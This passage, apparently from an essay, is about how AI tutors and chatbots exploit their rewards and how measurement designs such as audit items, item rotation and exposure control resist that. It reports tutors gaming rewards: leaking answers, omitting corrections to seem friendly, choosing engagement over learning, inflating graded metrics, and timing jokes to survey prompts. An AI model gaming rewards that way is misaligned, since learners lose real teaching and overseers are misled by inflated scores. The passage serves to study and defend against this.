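A post-test without the tutor is the best of these, since a student can't pass it just by copying the last hint. But even a small training run takes thousands of conversations, and few developers can arrange that many real lessons and tests. Much of this research therefore uses simulated students, usually language models prompted to behave like learners with particular gaps in their knowledge.

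A simulated student makes one shortcut especially attractive. If the tutor reveals the answer, the model playing the student has it in the conversation and can repeat it on the next question. It doesn't have to remember anything tomorrow. In 2025, David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues addressed this in a system called TutorRL by combining the simulated student's success with a judge's verdict. In simplified form, their reward is

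reward = s − λ(1 − p),

where s is the student's success rate after the conversation, p is 1 if the judge accepts the teaching and 0 if it doesn't (for instance because the tutor gave the answer away), and λ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose that revealing the answer brings the success rate to 0.95, while good hints bring it to 0.60. If the judge catches every leak, hints earn a higher reward than leaks as long as λ is above 0.35. But if λ is 0.5 and the judge misses more than 30% of leaks, revealing the answer earns the higher reward again, and training alone could push the miss rate that high.

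### Two failures on a simulated ward round

In a teaching ward round, a doctor discusses a patient with a group of medical students and guides them towards a diagnosis. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor for such groups. The tutor started as a small model that can read text and medical images, and it taught simulated students with different personalities and skill levels. Other models played the patient, a medical expert and a safety supervisor.

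Early rewards for general "education quality" went wrong in two ways. When the reward emphasized whether the group eventually reached the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it early. The apparent success rate rose, but the students no longer had to examine the evidence or discuss what they were unsure of. When the reward emphasized friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or omitted corrections, even if a student had drawn a dangerous conclusion about the patient. This resembles the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, except that here a missing correction could teach a future doctor something unsafe.

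The remedy has several parts:

1. A judge model scores each reply on separate criteria. Some concern the teaching, such as whether the tutor asks the whole group an open question instead of giving a statement or an answer. Others concern how well the tutor has analysed each student's thinking, and whether its medical content is correct and safe.
2. If a reply gets a negative score for factual correctness, patient safety or its required structure, the whole reward becomes −15. Otherwise the reward is the sum of the scores. A friendly tone therefore can't make up for dangerous advice.
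3. In the simulated ward rounds, the medical expert and the safety supervisor check each draft before the students receive it, and the tutor revises drafts that either of them rejects.

The share of replies that triggered the −15 penalty fell from 8% to 12% early in training to below 2% later. The penalty seems to matter. When He and colleagues removed it, the tutor's score for medical professionalism and safety on one set of cases fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10. Its teaching score barely changed (8.33 to 8.30), so that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

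The remedy for giving answers too early is less secure. The tutor no longer gains much by giving the diagnosis away, but the reward now depends on whether a reply looks like good teaching, so it has the weaknesses of any rubric. For example, "What on this X-ray might make us think of a scaphoid fracture?" is an open question to the group, but it also gives away the answer, and the judge has to recognize this each time.

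He and colleagues also planted errors in the reasoning of one simulated student per group and counted how often that student admitted and corrected the mistake in the next turn. The tutor succeeded in 88.5% of trials, compared with about 82% for GPT-4o. But language models playing students may give in more readily than people do, and a correction in the next turn doesn't show that a student would avoid the same mistake with another patient.

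Two further tests involved real people. Three medical education experts rated 100 dialogues and preferred the new tutor to OpenAI's o3 model, 8.73 to 8.41. Two hundred medical students who tried the tutors also rated the new one slightly higher, 8.61 to 8.42. These ratings suggest that the tutor is pleasant and sensible to use outside the simulator. They don't show that anyone learned more medicine, and He and colleagues say that measuring lasting gains will take longer trials.

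### Engagement without mastery

Many tutoring programs choose the next exercise rather than hold a conversation. Their developers often reward them for keeping students busy, because activity is easier to measure than learning. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) simulated what a training algorithm does with such a reward.

The paper's smallest example has only two actions. One earns an engagement reward of 1 but teaches the student nothing, while the other earns 0.6 and teaches something. As expected, an unconstrained tutor learned to choose the useless action 99.9% of the time. In a longer version with five concepts to learn in order, it chose the useless action 93% of the time.

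An obvious repair is to block bad actions after training. In the two-action example this reduced the tutor's reward almost to zero, because it had never learned to do anything else. MC-CPO (mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimization) puts the restrictions into the training itself:

1. The developer draws up a map of which concepts depend on which others. The system keeps an estimate between 0 and 1 of how well the student has mastered each concept.
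2. The tutor may offer a concept only if the student's estimated mastery of all its prerequisites is above a threshold, 0.7 in the larger simulations. The choice widens as the student learns.
3. Three costs record lack of progress, undemanding activities, and engagement without any gain in mastery. Each cost has a budget.
4. If the tutor exceeds a budget, the training algorithm increases the price of that cost and keeps increasing it until the tutor is back within the limit.

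The last step separates this from an ordinary penalty, whose size the developer fixes in advance. In the simulations with 15 and 25 concepts, fixed penalties had no visible effect on the tutor. Olukola and Rahimi explain that a student's mastery changes so little in any one step that the penalty gave the algorithm almost no signal to learn from.

MC-CPO reduced the problem but did not remove it. With 15 concepts, engagement fell by 5.5%, and an index that combines engagement with the three costs fell by 36%. But most of that improvement came from the tutor choosing more demanding activities, which roughly halved the corresponding cost. The cost for engagement without mastery fell by only 15%. In the five-concept example, the tutor still chose the useless action 30% of the time on average, and the result varied widely between runs.

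The researchers then analyzed records from two real learning platforms. On Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese site, 26.5% of the interactions they examined were correct answers that didn't raise the student's recorded mastery. On a Chinese mathematics platform, the figure was 3.1%. They treat these cases as evidence of engagement without learning. That seems too strong, because the same category includes a student who already knows how to add fractions and gets one more sum right, and a student who needs several correct answers before the platform raises their level.

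Tutors trained with MC-CPO on environments built from these records produced 18% and 54% more mastery than the alternatives. However, only the map of concepts came from the records. The tutors taught no real students, only a simulated learner whose mastery rose according to an equation. The result for the Chinese platform is also hard to treat as independent evidence. The unconstrained tutor's engagement, index and three costs match those from the earlier 15-concept simulation in every digit that both report, even though the platform's environment had 14 concepts and a different map.

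Simulations like these are good for finding out what a reward encourages, since a tutor that exploits a simulated student will probably behave similarly with a real one. They are much weaker evidence that a remedy works, because real students forget, get bored and ask friends for answers.

### What happens with real students

The best-known experiment, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, took place in a Turkish high school in 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group used only its notes and textbook. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor was also given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. After the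 practice, all the students took an exam without AI.

| Compared with notes and textbook | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Practice accuracy would have been a bad reward here. It made both tutors look very helpful, but neither improved exam results and GPT Base lowered them. Asking the students wouldn't have helped much, because those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others.

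The guardrails clearly prevented harm, but the experiment can't show which of them did so. GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, whereas GPT Tutor was given the solutions, so the two differed in accuracy as well as in teaching style. Students also took the exam in the same session as the practice, so it tested whether they could work without help, but not what they would remember a month later.

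OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the company's own randomized trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through a problem instead of simply answering. The trial included more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. The control group used Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. Neuroscience scores did not clearly differ between the groups, though technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

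The analysis counted everyone who was offered study mode, including those who hardly used it, which makes the result more realistic and probably smaller. It doesn't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT, because no participant used the ordinary version.

### Later tests and later courses

Trials that test students later, or on other material, have had mixed results. In a 2025 study by André Barcaui, 120 undergraduates prepared a topic either with ChatGPT or by traditional means. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the other group 68.5%. The students used ChatGPT as they liked, so this result, like the one for GPT Base, is evidence about unrestricted help.

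More structured teaching has done better. Martín De Simone and colleagues reported in 2025 on a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, where students worked on English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on the programme's own test. They also did better on their regular end-of-year exams, which covered far more than the programme had, so coaching for one test is an unlikely explanation. But the control group had no extra lessons, and some of the gain may have come from the extra time with a teacher.

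In a small British trial that Google and the tutoring company Eedi published the same year, human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students received them. Students tutored this way solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for students who had only a human tutor. A new topic is a demanding test because the tutor can't have given away the answers. Google DeepMind (2026) has since run a much larger randomized trial, which tracked the mathematics progress of 1,763 students in Sierra Leone over eight weeks. The country's education minister called the results strong evidence that carefully designed AI can help students learn.

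Surveys can't show whether chatbots help or harm learning. According to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean review of a recent OpenAI report, students in the international PISA study who said they used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't. But struggling students may turn to chatbots more often, and the OECD's Andreas Schleicher, who reported the difference, warned against reading it as cause and effect.

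People hope to keep what they learn for much longer than eight weeks. The best study of the longer term looked at human teachers. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in required courses, gives every section of a course the same exams, and then requires the students to take further courses. In 2010 Scott Carrell and James West used the records of more than 10,000 students to compare professors by how well their students did in their courses and in later ones.

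In introductory calculus, the professors whose students did best in the course tended to have students who did worse in the later courses that built on it. Students gave better evaluations to professors who raised current grades and worse ones to those who improved later performance. Less experienced professors were more likely to raise current grades, and more experienced professors were more likely to improve later performance. Carrell and West suggest that the experienced professors may have taught the subject more broadly or deeply, and the others may have kept closer to the exam.

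A college that promoted calculus professors on exam results, student ratings or both would have tended to promote the wrong people. The differences between professors were small, and a military academy with required courses is unusual. Students who got a flattering first grade may also have worked less hard later. But these differences came only from ordinary variation between professors, and training an AI tutor on end-of-course scores or ratings would push it much further in the same direction.

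This also makes poor ratings hard to interpret. Estonia's national AI programme for schools, AI Leap, gives students a learning app that is meant to guide them instead of doing their work for them. Park reports an average satisfaction of 3.07 out of 5 among 182 respondents and a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning that people who would advise others against the app far outnumbered its enthusiasts. Students may have rated the app poorly because it is bad or because it makes them work, and only a test of what they have learned can distinguish these explanations. The programme at least isn't trying to increase use of the app for its own sake, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*.

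### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI wants to measure such effects over months instead of relying on a single exam. In March 2026 it announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. OpenAI lists five parts:

- instructions that adapt ChatGPT's behaviour to a particular approach to teaching
- classifiers that find "learning moments" in conversations, after removing identifying details, and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors
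- graders that score each of these moments by whether the learner reached their goal and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles
- graders that follow the same learner over time and look for changes in persistence, engagement and planning
- established tests from other organizations, for abilities such as memory, creativity and critical thinking, which students take through ChatGPT before, during and after the period of use

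Schools and governments can add their own exam scores, classroom observations and attendance records.

There is a good case for a broader measure, because a tutor might raise exam scores while making students less willing to struggle with a problem alone, which an ordinary exam wouldn't detect. OpenAI also has records of students' ChatGPT use that outside researchers can't easily get.

But OpenAI also intends the suite to "create a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes". That would make its scores optimization targets, and some of them look easy to raise without more learning because they come from conversations that the tutor helps to shape. If a grader counts how often students plan their work, a tutor can raise the count by asking "What's your plan?" at the start of every exercise. If another grader treats a long attempt at a problem as persistence, the tutor can get a better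 score by giving slower or vaguer hints. If a third measures how well students recall earlier conversations, the tutor can ask about the easiest parts.

The standardized tests and school exams are harder to influence this way. A tutor that is good at producing plans won't help a student who can't solve an equation in a school exam. The suite's value as evidence will therefore depend heavily on which parts OpenAI uses to improve its models and which it uses to show that they work.

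Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is openly cynical about OpenAI reporting mixed results and then inventing a new measure for its own product. The timing looks awkward, since OpenAI announced the measurement suite together with the unclear result in neuroscience. Still, OpenAI is right that one exam is weak evidence of lasting learning, and that would be true even if both results had been good. A stronger reason for concern is that one company would supply the tutor, help define good learning and run the software that grades it. If the tutor and the graders reflect the same mistaken idea of good teaching, the scores will agree with each other and the mistake will be hard to see.

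OpenAI's influence over the measures may also spread. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* says that the company's deployments in national school systems begin as research partnerships that use the suite. Eight partners have joined so far, including Estonia, Greece, Kazakhstan and Jordan. The SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* reports that OpenAI has also started a research network, the Learning Lab, to develop shared research questions and measures. Shared measures make studies easier to compare, but a flaw in one measure would affect every study that uses it.

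The outside partners provide some protection. The University of Tartu, with Stanford and OpenAI, is running a randomized trial in Estonia that combines students' chat logs with standardized measures. OpenAI expected nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 to take part over several months. When OpenAI announced the suite, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted that no long-term results had been published. OpenAI's education report of November 2026, which Park summarizes, still contained no measured learning outcomes. Its evidence from Estonia was mostly teachers' own accounts, such as an estimate that AI saved them 1.8 hours a week.

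The same report tells governments that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto. This is good advice for judging OpenAI's own suite. Jaan Aru, a scientist at Tartu who is working on the validation, said in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026) that learning takes time and that nobody can optimize it down to 15 or 30 minutes. The most convincing result for the Estonian trial would be better performance on exams that Estonian schools set and mark themselves, taken some months after the students last used the tutor.

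## Rotating items and changing question formats

A tutor or chatbot can prepare people for particular questions only if it can predict those questions. Designers can make prediction harder by replacing or varying the questions, a practice called *item rotation*. They can also change the answer format or the scoring method. Most experience with item rotation comes from school tests.

### New questions in old patterns

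New York's state tests used new questions every year, but *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) shows how little they varied. One eighth-grade standard required pupils to apply percentages to things like tax, interest and sale prices. The state set 12 questions on it in five years, and 11 gave an amount and a percentage and asked for the product, sometimes also requiring pupils to add it to the amount or subtract it. A seventh-grade standard on scientific notation got five questions in four years, and four asked for the largest of four numbers. Pupils could often answer these by picking the biggest exponent, without knowing what an exponent is.

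Test writers reuse patterns because doing so is cheaper than starting from scratch and keeps the difficulty steady from year to year. Koretz adds that teachers and parents may protest loudly when an important test surprises them.

Changing only the numbers in a question is not enough. Koretz and Béguin cite a 2004 study of mathematics questions from the Graduate Record Exam, in which people generally did better on close variants of a question than on questions that tested the same mathematics in a different style.

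### Audit items

Making a whole test unpredictable every year would take a huge number of new questions. As a compromise, Koretz and Béguin proposed the *self-monitoring assessment*, which needs fewer. Most of the test stays the same, but the designers add some *audit items* to show whether gains extend beyond the predictable questions.

A *content audit item* covers something that matters to the conclusion but that the test normally leaves out. A *style audit item* covers familiar content in an unfamiliar way. For example, pupils who have memorized the ratio 3:4:5 instead of learning the Pythagorean theorem can still work out that a right triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 has a longest side of 10. A style audit item might allow a calculator and give short sides of 4 and 7. The answer is √65, or about 8.1, which pupils can't get from the memorized ratio. A pupil who understands the theorem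 can answer both questions.

Suppose that in the first year of a test, before anyone has had time to prepare for it, pupils get 60% of the routine items and 50% of the audit items right. Three years later they get 75% and 54%. Then

estimated inflation = gain on routine items − gain on audit items = 15 − 4 = 11 points.

The first-year results are essential because the audit items may simply be harder, and the later gap of 21 points is difficult to interpret without knowing that it started at 10. The estimate is likely to be too low if some of the preparation also helps with the audit items.

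Percentages are a rough measure here, since going from 50% to 54% may take more or less learning than going from 90% to 94%. Testing specialists usually put both kinds of item on a common scale with a model such as

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))),

where θ is the pupil's ability, β is the item's difficulty, α is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker pupils, and γ is the chance of a lucky guess. They estimate the item values in the first year and later check whether the routine items have become easier relative to the audit items.

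Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit items arrive.

| Design | When the audit items arrive | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static (IIS) | First year, with the same items every year | Total inflation | Designers must guess what schools will coach, and teachers may come to recognize the items |
| Dynamic (IID) | Several sets tried out in the first year, then used in turn | Total inflation | Needs many varied items before any pattern is visible |
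| Added later (PIN) | After two or more years | Later inflation, and differences between schools | Can't reveal how much inflation had already occurred |
| Combined (IPIN) | Some in the first year, more later | Total inflation, if the first set stays unspoiled | Takes up the most space in the test |
| Outside pupils (PIEC) | At any time, once pupils elsewhere have answered both kinds of item | Total inflation | Expensive, and the outside pupils may not try hard |

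The last design would suit AI tutors better than it suits states. A state has to persuade schools elsewhere to give up time for its benefit, but a developer can try out both kinds of item on students who haven't used the tutor yet.

But the developer may not want to use audit items. Koretz and Béguin point out that, at least in the medium term, these items can only leave a reported gain unchanged or make it look smaller, so someone with no stake in the gain may have to insist on them.

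### Three pilots in New York

Koretz and colleagues tested the idea on New York's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8, where people already agreed that scores were inflated. In the first pilot, they put six audit items into each form of a trial test that didn't count. In the second, they added up to four to each form of the real test. In the third, they used questions that the state's contractor had written on previously untested standards after the state promised to make its tests less predictable.

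This produced about two dozen separate trials. None had a first-year baseline, so the researchers couldn't measure total inflation. Instead, they checked whether the gap between routine and audit items was larger for "bubble students," the pupils schools had the most reason to coach. They defined these as pupils who had missed the proficiency mark by up to three points the year before.

The method worked in grade 4, where seven of the eight forms gave usable results and all seven showed a significantly larger gap for bubble students. Low-income students also had a larger gap in the third pilot, though the difference was only about a third as big. Most of the grade 7 forms failed because the audit items were hardly more difficult than the routine ones. The researchers had deliberately changed very little about many items, so that only novelty could explain a gap, and they may not have changed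 enough. In one grade of the third pilot, the state seems to have made the whole test less predictable. This was good for the test, but the audit items no longer stood out, so the audit had no gap to detect.

Noise was a problem throughout. A gap is the difference between two scores, and here one of them often came from four questions. If both scores have the same spread, then

reliability of the gap = (average of the two reliabilities − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation).

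With reliabilities of 0.9 for the routine items and 0.4 for the audit items, and a correlation of 0.55, the gap has a reliability of only 0.22. The actual values were usually lower. They exceeded 0.10 on five of the eight grade 4 forms and on only two forms in the other grades. Audit items can therefore provide some information about large groups of pupils, but a single pupil's gap is nearly meaningless. In their abstract, Koretz and colleagues conclude that the audit worked as expected in many trials and that the failures show a need for more research on item design.

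Other specialists doubted audit items from the start. *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items* (Briggs, 2010) proposes experiments instead. The Kenyan trial of teacher prizes was such an experiment, with a randomly chosen comparison group and a second exam. A state that has tested every pupil for years no longer has such a group, which is a good reason to use audit items there. AI companies routinely assign users to different versions at random, so they could use both experiments and audit items.

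Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010) caution in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* that computerized adaptive tests, which give different people different questions, need a suitable statistical model as well as a large and varied stock of items to stay secure. Both conditions are hard to meet when many people want to raise the scores.

### How fast an item pool leaks

An *item pool* is the set of questions a computer draws from to assemble each person's test. Suppose a pool has 300 questions and each test uses 30 of them, chosen at random. Each question then appears in 10% of tests, and two people's tests share three questions on average.

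If people tell a tutor, human or AI, what was on their tests, the share of the pool that it has seen after m tests is on average

1 − (1 − 30/300)ᵐ.

The share of questions leaked is 65% after 10 tests and 99% after 44. If the tutor drills students on the answers it has seen, a student who would have scored 60% can expect to score 86% after 10 leaked tests, by getting all of the leaked questions right and 60% of the rest.

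A pool ten times as large lasts for about ten times as many tests, so 99% of it would leak after about 460 tests. That might protect a test from one tutor in one town, but an AI tutor with a million students could collect questions from that many tests in an afternoon. The students would still have to memorize 3,000 answers, and at some point learning the subject is easier. The economist Eric Hanushek has suggested that if a pool covers all the relevant material, schools could publish it. This works well for vocabulary. In algebra, a tutor could still look for patterns that make the pool easier to master than the subject.

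### Exposure control

After each answer, an adaptive test selects the question that will reveal the most about the person's ability, so it tends to use the same few questions repeatedly. People who take the test can then share these questions. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea point out in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* that the testing company also wastes money on questions that hardly anyone sees.

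The simplest remedies add some chance to the choice. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* describes the 4-3-2-1 rule, under which the computer gives the best question with a probability of 40%, and the next three with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%. The most popular questions still appear too often, so in 1985 Sympson and Hetter introduced a separate limit for each question:

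1. The designers choose a maximum exposure rate, say 20% of tests.
2. They simulate thousands of test takers and record how often the computer selects each question.
3. Every question gets an exposure parameter k. If the computer selected a question in 80% of the simulated tests, its k is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Questions already below the maximum get a k of 1.
4. The designers simulate the test again, because holding back the popular questions increases demand for their closest substitutes. They adjust the parameters until no question appears in much more than 20% of tests.
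5. In the real test, the computer selects the best question and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below k, the person gets the question. Otherwise the computer sets it aside and tries the next best.

van der Linden (2003), in *Some Alternatives to Sympson-Hetter Item-Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, explains why the repeated simulations can be slow and may never reach acceptable values. They take longest when the designers want a limit at each level of ability. Such limits matter, because a question that appears in 10% of all tests might appear in every test taken by the strongest tenth of candidates, who could then share it with one another.

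Later methods avoid some of this work. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, by Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, covers those published up to 2005. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* tested a newer method in simulations. It used almost the whole item pool and needed no simulations beforehand.

The average exposure rate always equals the test length divided by the pool size, so no method of selecting questions can lower it. With a pool of 300 questions and 30 per test, the average is 10%, so a limit of 5% is impossible. To lower the average, designers need a bigger pool or a shorter test, and *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993) noted that large pools are expensive.

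### Matrix sampling

If only the average of a group matters, nobody has to answer every question. In *matrix sampling*, designers might divide 120 questions among six booklets of 20 and hand these out at random. Each pupil answers one booklet, but the group's average covers all 120 questions. A teacher who wants to raise that average has to prepare pupils for six times as much material as one booklet contains.

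The drawback of matrix sampling is that pupils with different booklets take different tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Koretz suggests scoring pupils on questions they all answer and judging schools only on the questions that vary. An AI company comparing two versions of a product usually needs only averages, so it could use matrix sampling with little disadvantage.

### The cost of linking

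A school system that changes its test questions every year can't tell whether pupils have improved just by comparing percentage scores, because this year's questions may be harder. The usual solution is to repeat some of last year's questions and use them to link the two tests, but those are the questions people have had a chance to prepare for.

Drilling the questions that two tests share can inflate scores on the whole test. For example, last year's and this year's tests might each have 30 new questions and 10 shared ones, with equally able pupils and equally hard new questions. Last year's pupils got 60% of both kinds right. This year's pupils also get 60% of the new questions right, but they get 70% of the shared ones because schools have drilled them. Anyone who links the tests in the usual way will conclude from the shared questions that pupils have improved. They will then infer that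 this year's new questions are harder, because pupils still got only 60% of them right, and adjust everyone's score upward.

Keeping the shared questions secret doesn't prevent this. Koretz explains that teachers may remember them, and that they usually resemble the rest of the test, so preparation for other questions carries over. The standard check is to look for shared questions that have become easier or harder relative to the others. If they have all become easier together, none of them stands out. Invariance tests on a wellbeing scale similarly fail to detect a chatbot's influence when it raises the answer to every question in proportion to the question's loading.

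More unusual questions would be harder to prepare for, but people would also notice and remember them. The economist Derek Neal would avoid linking scores across years where money is at stake. Rewarding schools requires only a ranking within one year, so the content and format of the test used for rewards could change freely, and a second test without rewards would track progress. Koretz finds this intriguing but worries about the extra testing time and about unstable rankings from year to year. Some instability may be unavoidable, though, and the stability of a predictable test is partly an illusion because it comes from testing the same small part of the subject every time.

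Developers of AI tutors can often do without linking. If they randomly assign students to an old or a new version of the tutor and give both groups the same unused exam, the comparison is fair however hard the exam is. They can then discard the exam, but they would need a new one for each comparison and couldn't graph progress over five years.

### Questions written by AI

AI has made new questions much cheaper to produce. In 2025, Calvin Isley and colleagues had a language model write exam questions, then criticize and revise them over several rounds. Nearly 1,700 students in 91 American college classes answered the resulting questions, which worked about as well as those experts had written for standardized exams.

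The same year, Alex Law and colleagues compared questions written by GPT-4o and by human experts for an emergency medicine exam. The AI's questions were somewhat easier, but they separated stronger from weaker candidates about equally well and took roughly a quarter of the working time to produce. They also tested recall more and reasoning less. Reviewers found factual errors in 6% of them and an unsuitable level of difficulty in 14%. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so these error rates have probably fallen.

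New questions have to be calibrated as well as written. Before a question can go into a calibrated pool, real people have to answer it so that the designers can estimate its difficulty. If each of 3,000 questions needs 500 answers and every volunteer answers 30, calibration takes 50,000 volunteers, any of whom may pass the questions on.

AI-written questions could also be predictable even when they are new. If a model writes thousands of questions from the same instructions, they will share patterns, such as relying on one kind of wrong answer or tending to make the correct option the longest. A tutor trained on those questions could teach students to exploit the patterns, especially if the same model powers both the tutor and the exam. Some human-written questions would then be useful for checking whether students' scores depend on those patterns.

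### Rotating wellbeing and satisfaction questions

Diener's five statements have stayed the same since 1985, but a few health questionnaires already allow items to be rotated. The best known is PROMIS, the Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System, funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Its depression bank has 28 calibrated items, and an adaptive version usually uses 4 to 12 of them. Two patients can answer different items and still get comparable scores. Researchers have linked the PHQ-9 to this scale, so Medicare's ACCESS scheme could in principle stop asking every patient the same nine questions.

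Whether rotating items would help depends on what the optimizer has learned to do. Suppose a bank has 50 statements about life satisfaction and each user rates five of them, chosen at random. In the earlier example, a chatbot raised the answers to two particular statements by one point each, which added 2 points to a fixed five-item scale. With the bank, each user has only a 10% chance of seeing each of those statements, so the average gain falls to 0.2 points, a 90% reduction in the inflation.

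If the chatbot puts users in a better mood, and this adds 0.4 points to every answer, the total rises by 2 points whichever five statements they get. The same happens if the chatbot has taught them to judge their lives by easier standards. Drawing items from a bank doesn't prevent this, because users are judging their own lives in every item. The answers may even fit the bank's statistical model perfectly, and the model's estimate of life satisfaction will rise.

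Rotating the wording also makes trends harder to interpret. In 2009 the polling company Gallup asked a random half of its American respondents about politics before asking them to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Angus Deaton found that the political questions lowered the ratings by more than half a point. Most context effects of this kind are much smaller, but a company that keeps changing its survey could mistake a context effect for an effect of its chatbot. A company comparing two versions of its chatbot should ask users of both the same mix of questions in the same period.

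Changing what a satisfaction survey asks about helps more than rewording its questions, because "Were you satisfied?" and "Did you like this reply?" reward much the same behaviour. If a company sometimes asks whether the reply mentioned a drawback the user hadn't thought of, flattery is rewarded less. But rotating questions doesn't help when users lack the relevant information. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, customers who didn't know their bookings had failed would have answered any question about the service favourably.

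### Forced choice

Forced choice stops people from agreeing with everything. A job applicant has to pick whether "I work hard" or "I stay calm under pressure" describes them better, instead of rating each separately. If both sound equally good to an employer, the applicant has no obvious way to cheat.

Simple scoring of such choices has a serious defect. Everybody hands out the same number of points, so a high score on one trait forces a low score on another, and comparisons between people make little sense. In 2011 Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a better method, which builds on Louis Thurstone's work from the 1920s. It assumes that statement i has a certain appeal to each person,

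tᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢθᵢ + εᵢ,

where μᵢ is the statement's general appeal, θᵢ is the person's level of the trait it describes, λᵢ is the loading and εᵢ is random error. The person prefers statement i to statement k when tᵢ is greater than tₖ. With enough choices, researchers can estimate each trait on a scale that allows comparisons between people.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Mengyang Cao and Fritz Drasgow found that forced-choice scores were on average less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher when the stakes were high. On ordinary rating scales the difference is about half a standard deviation. But the format works only if the statements in each pair are equally attractive. Simulations by Paul-Christian Bürkner and colleagues in the same year showed that such pairs give poor estimates unless the questionnaire covers many traits. Pairing a flattering statement with an unflattering one improves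 the estimates but makes the better-looking answer obvious.

Forced choice is also a poor way to find out whether someone is happier than last year, because the formula depends on the difference between tᵢ and tₖ. If a chatbot's cheerfulness adds the same amount to both, the difference doesn't change and the bias disappears, but so does any improvement in the user's whole life that raises both equally. Forced choice can still show that someone is happier with their friends than with their job.

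A forced-choice format also doesn't stop people from preferring the wrong thing. Most reward models learn from forced choices between two replies, and chatbots trained with those models still learned to flatter.

### Anchoring vignettes

Vignettes address changes in people's standards. The respondent rates their own life and the life of an imaginary person, whose description stays the same every time. Suppose a user rates their own life 5 in March and 6 in June, but their rating of the imaginary person rises from 4 to 5. Their own rating is still one point higher, so they are probably rating more generously rather than feeling more satisfied.

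Gary King and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2004 with a question about how much say people had in government. In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans, who had recently voted a ruling party out of office. Adjusting the answers using the vignettes reversed the order. More than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an imaginary person who suffered in silence.

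The correction requires that people judge themselves and the imaginary person by the same standards, and that everyone understands the description in the same way. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested these assumptions in 2011 on older people's ratings of their memory and physical abilities in England, and rejected both. A weaker test gave more support to the first assumption for memory.

A chatbot could easily break the first assumption. If it spends months telling a user how well they are coping, the user may start to rate themselves more generously without changing how they rate a stranger in a vignette. The correction would then treat the whole rise in their self-ratings as real improvement. Vignettes also make surveys longer, and a developer who reuses the same few gives the optimizer another fixed target.

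### Asking at random times, or later

In *experience sampling*, people report how they feel when their phone prompts them at random moments during the day. Suppose a daily conversation with a chatbot lifts a user's mood by one point for an hour. A survey at the end of the conversation would record the full point. The average response to random prompts over 16 waking hours would rise by only 1/16 of a point, or about 0.06, which is accurate because the user felt better for only one of those hours.

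Asking people how they feel in the moment also avoids relying on memory, a known weakness of ordinary surveys. But momentary mood differs from life satisfaction. Raising a small child or training for a marathon can be unpleasant much of the time and still be among the things someone values most. Frequent prompts are also a burden. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Cornelia Wrzus and Andreas Neubauer found that participants answered 79% of prompts on average, and participants may well have skipped the rest when they were busy or upset.

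The optimizer must not be able to detect the random survey times. A companion app that can read the phone's notifications could learn to send a joke whenever a survey is due. Even if the times are hidden, a feed that keeps someone mildly amused all day would score well.

Delayed follow-up filters out effects that wear off, such as the temporary lift that Luettgau and colleagues found after conversations. Like hindsight ratings, it is less effective against lasting false beliefs or lowered standards, and unhappy users can drop out before the follow-up.

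### Hidden and randomized scoring weights

A payer could also keep the questions and hide how much each one counts. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this idea in 2018 for workers with two tasks. Uncertainty about the weights led workers to divide their effort more evenly, but it also exposed them to more risk. Hiding the weights was more likely to be worthwhile when the employer needed both tasks done well and the workers disliked risk.

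The last condition is a problem for AI. Imagine that a tutor has ten hours, that each hour adds 2 points to the skill it teaches, and that a coin toss afterwards decides whether the exam covers equations or word problems. Ten hours of equations will earn 20 points or none. Five hours of each will earn 10 points for certain. A nervous teacher will split the time. A training algorithm that maximizes average reward has no reason to, because both plans average 10 points. In general,

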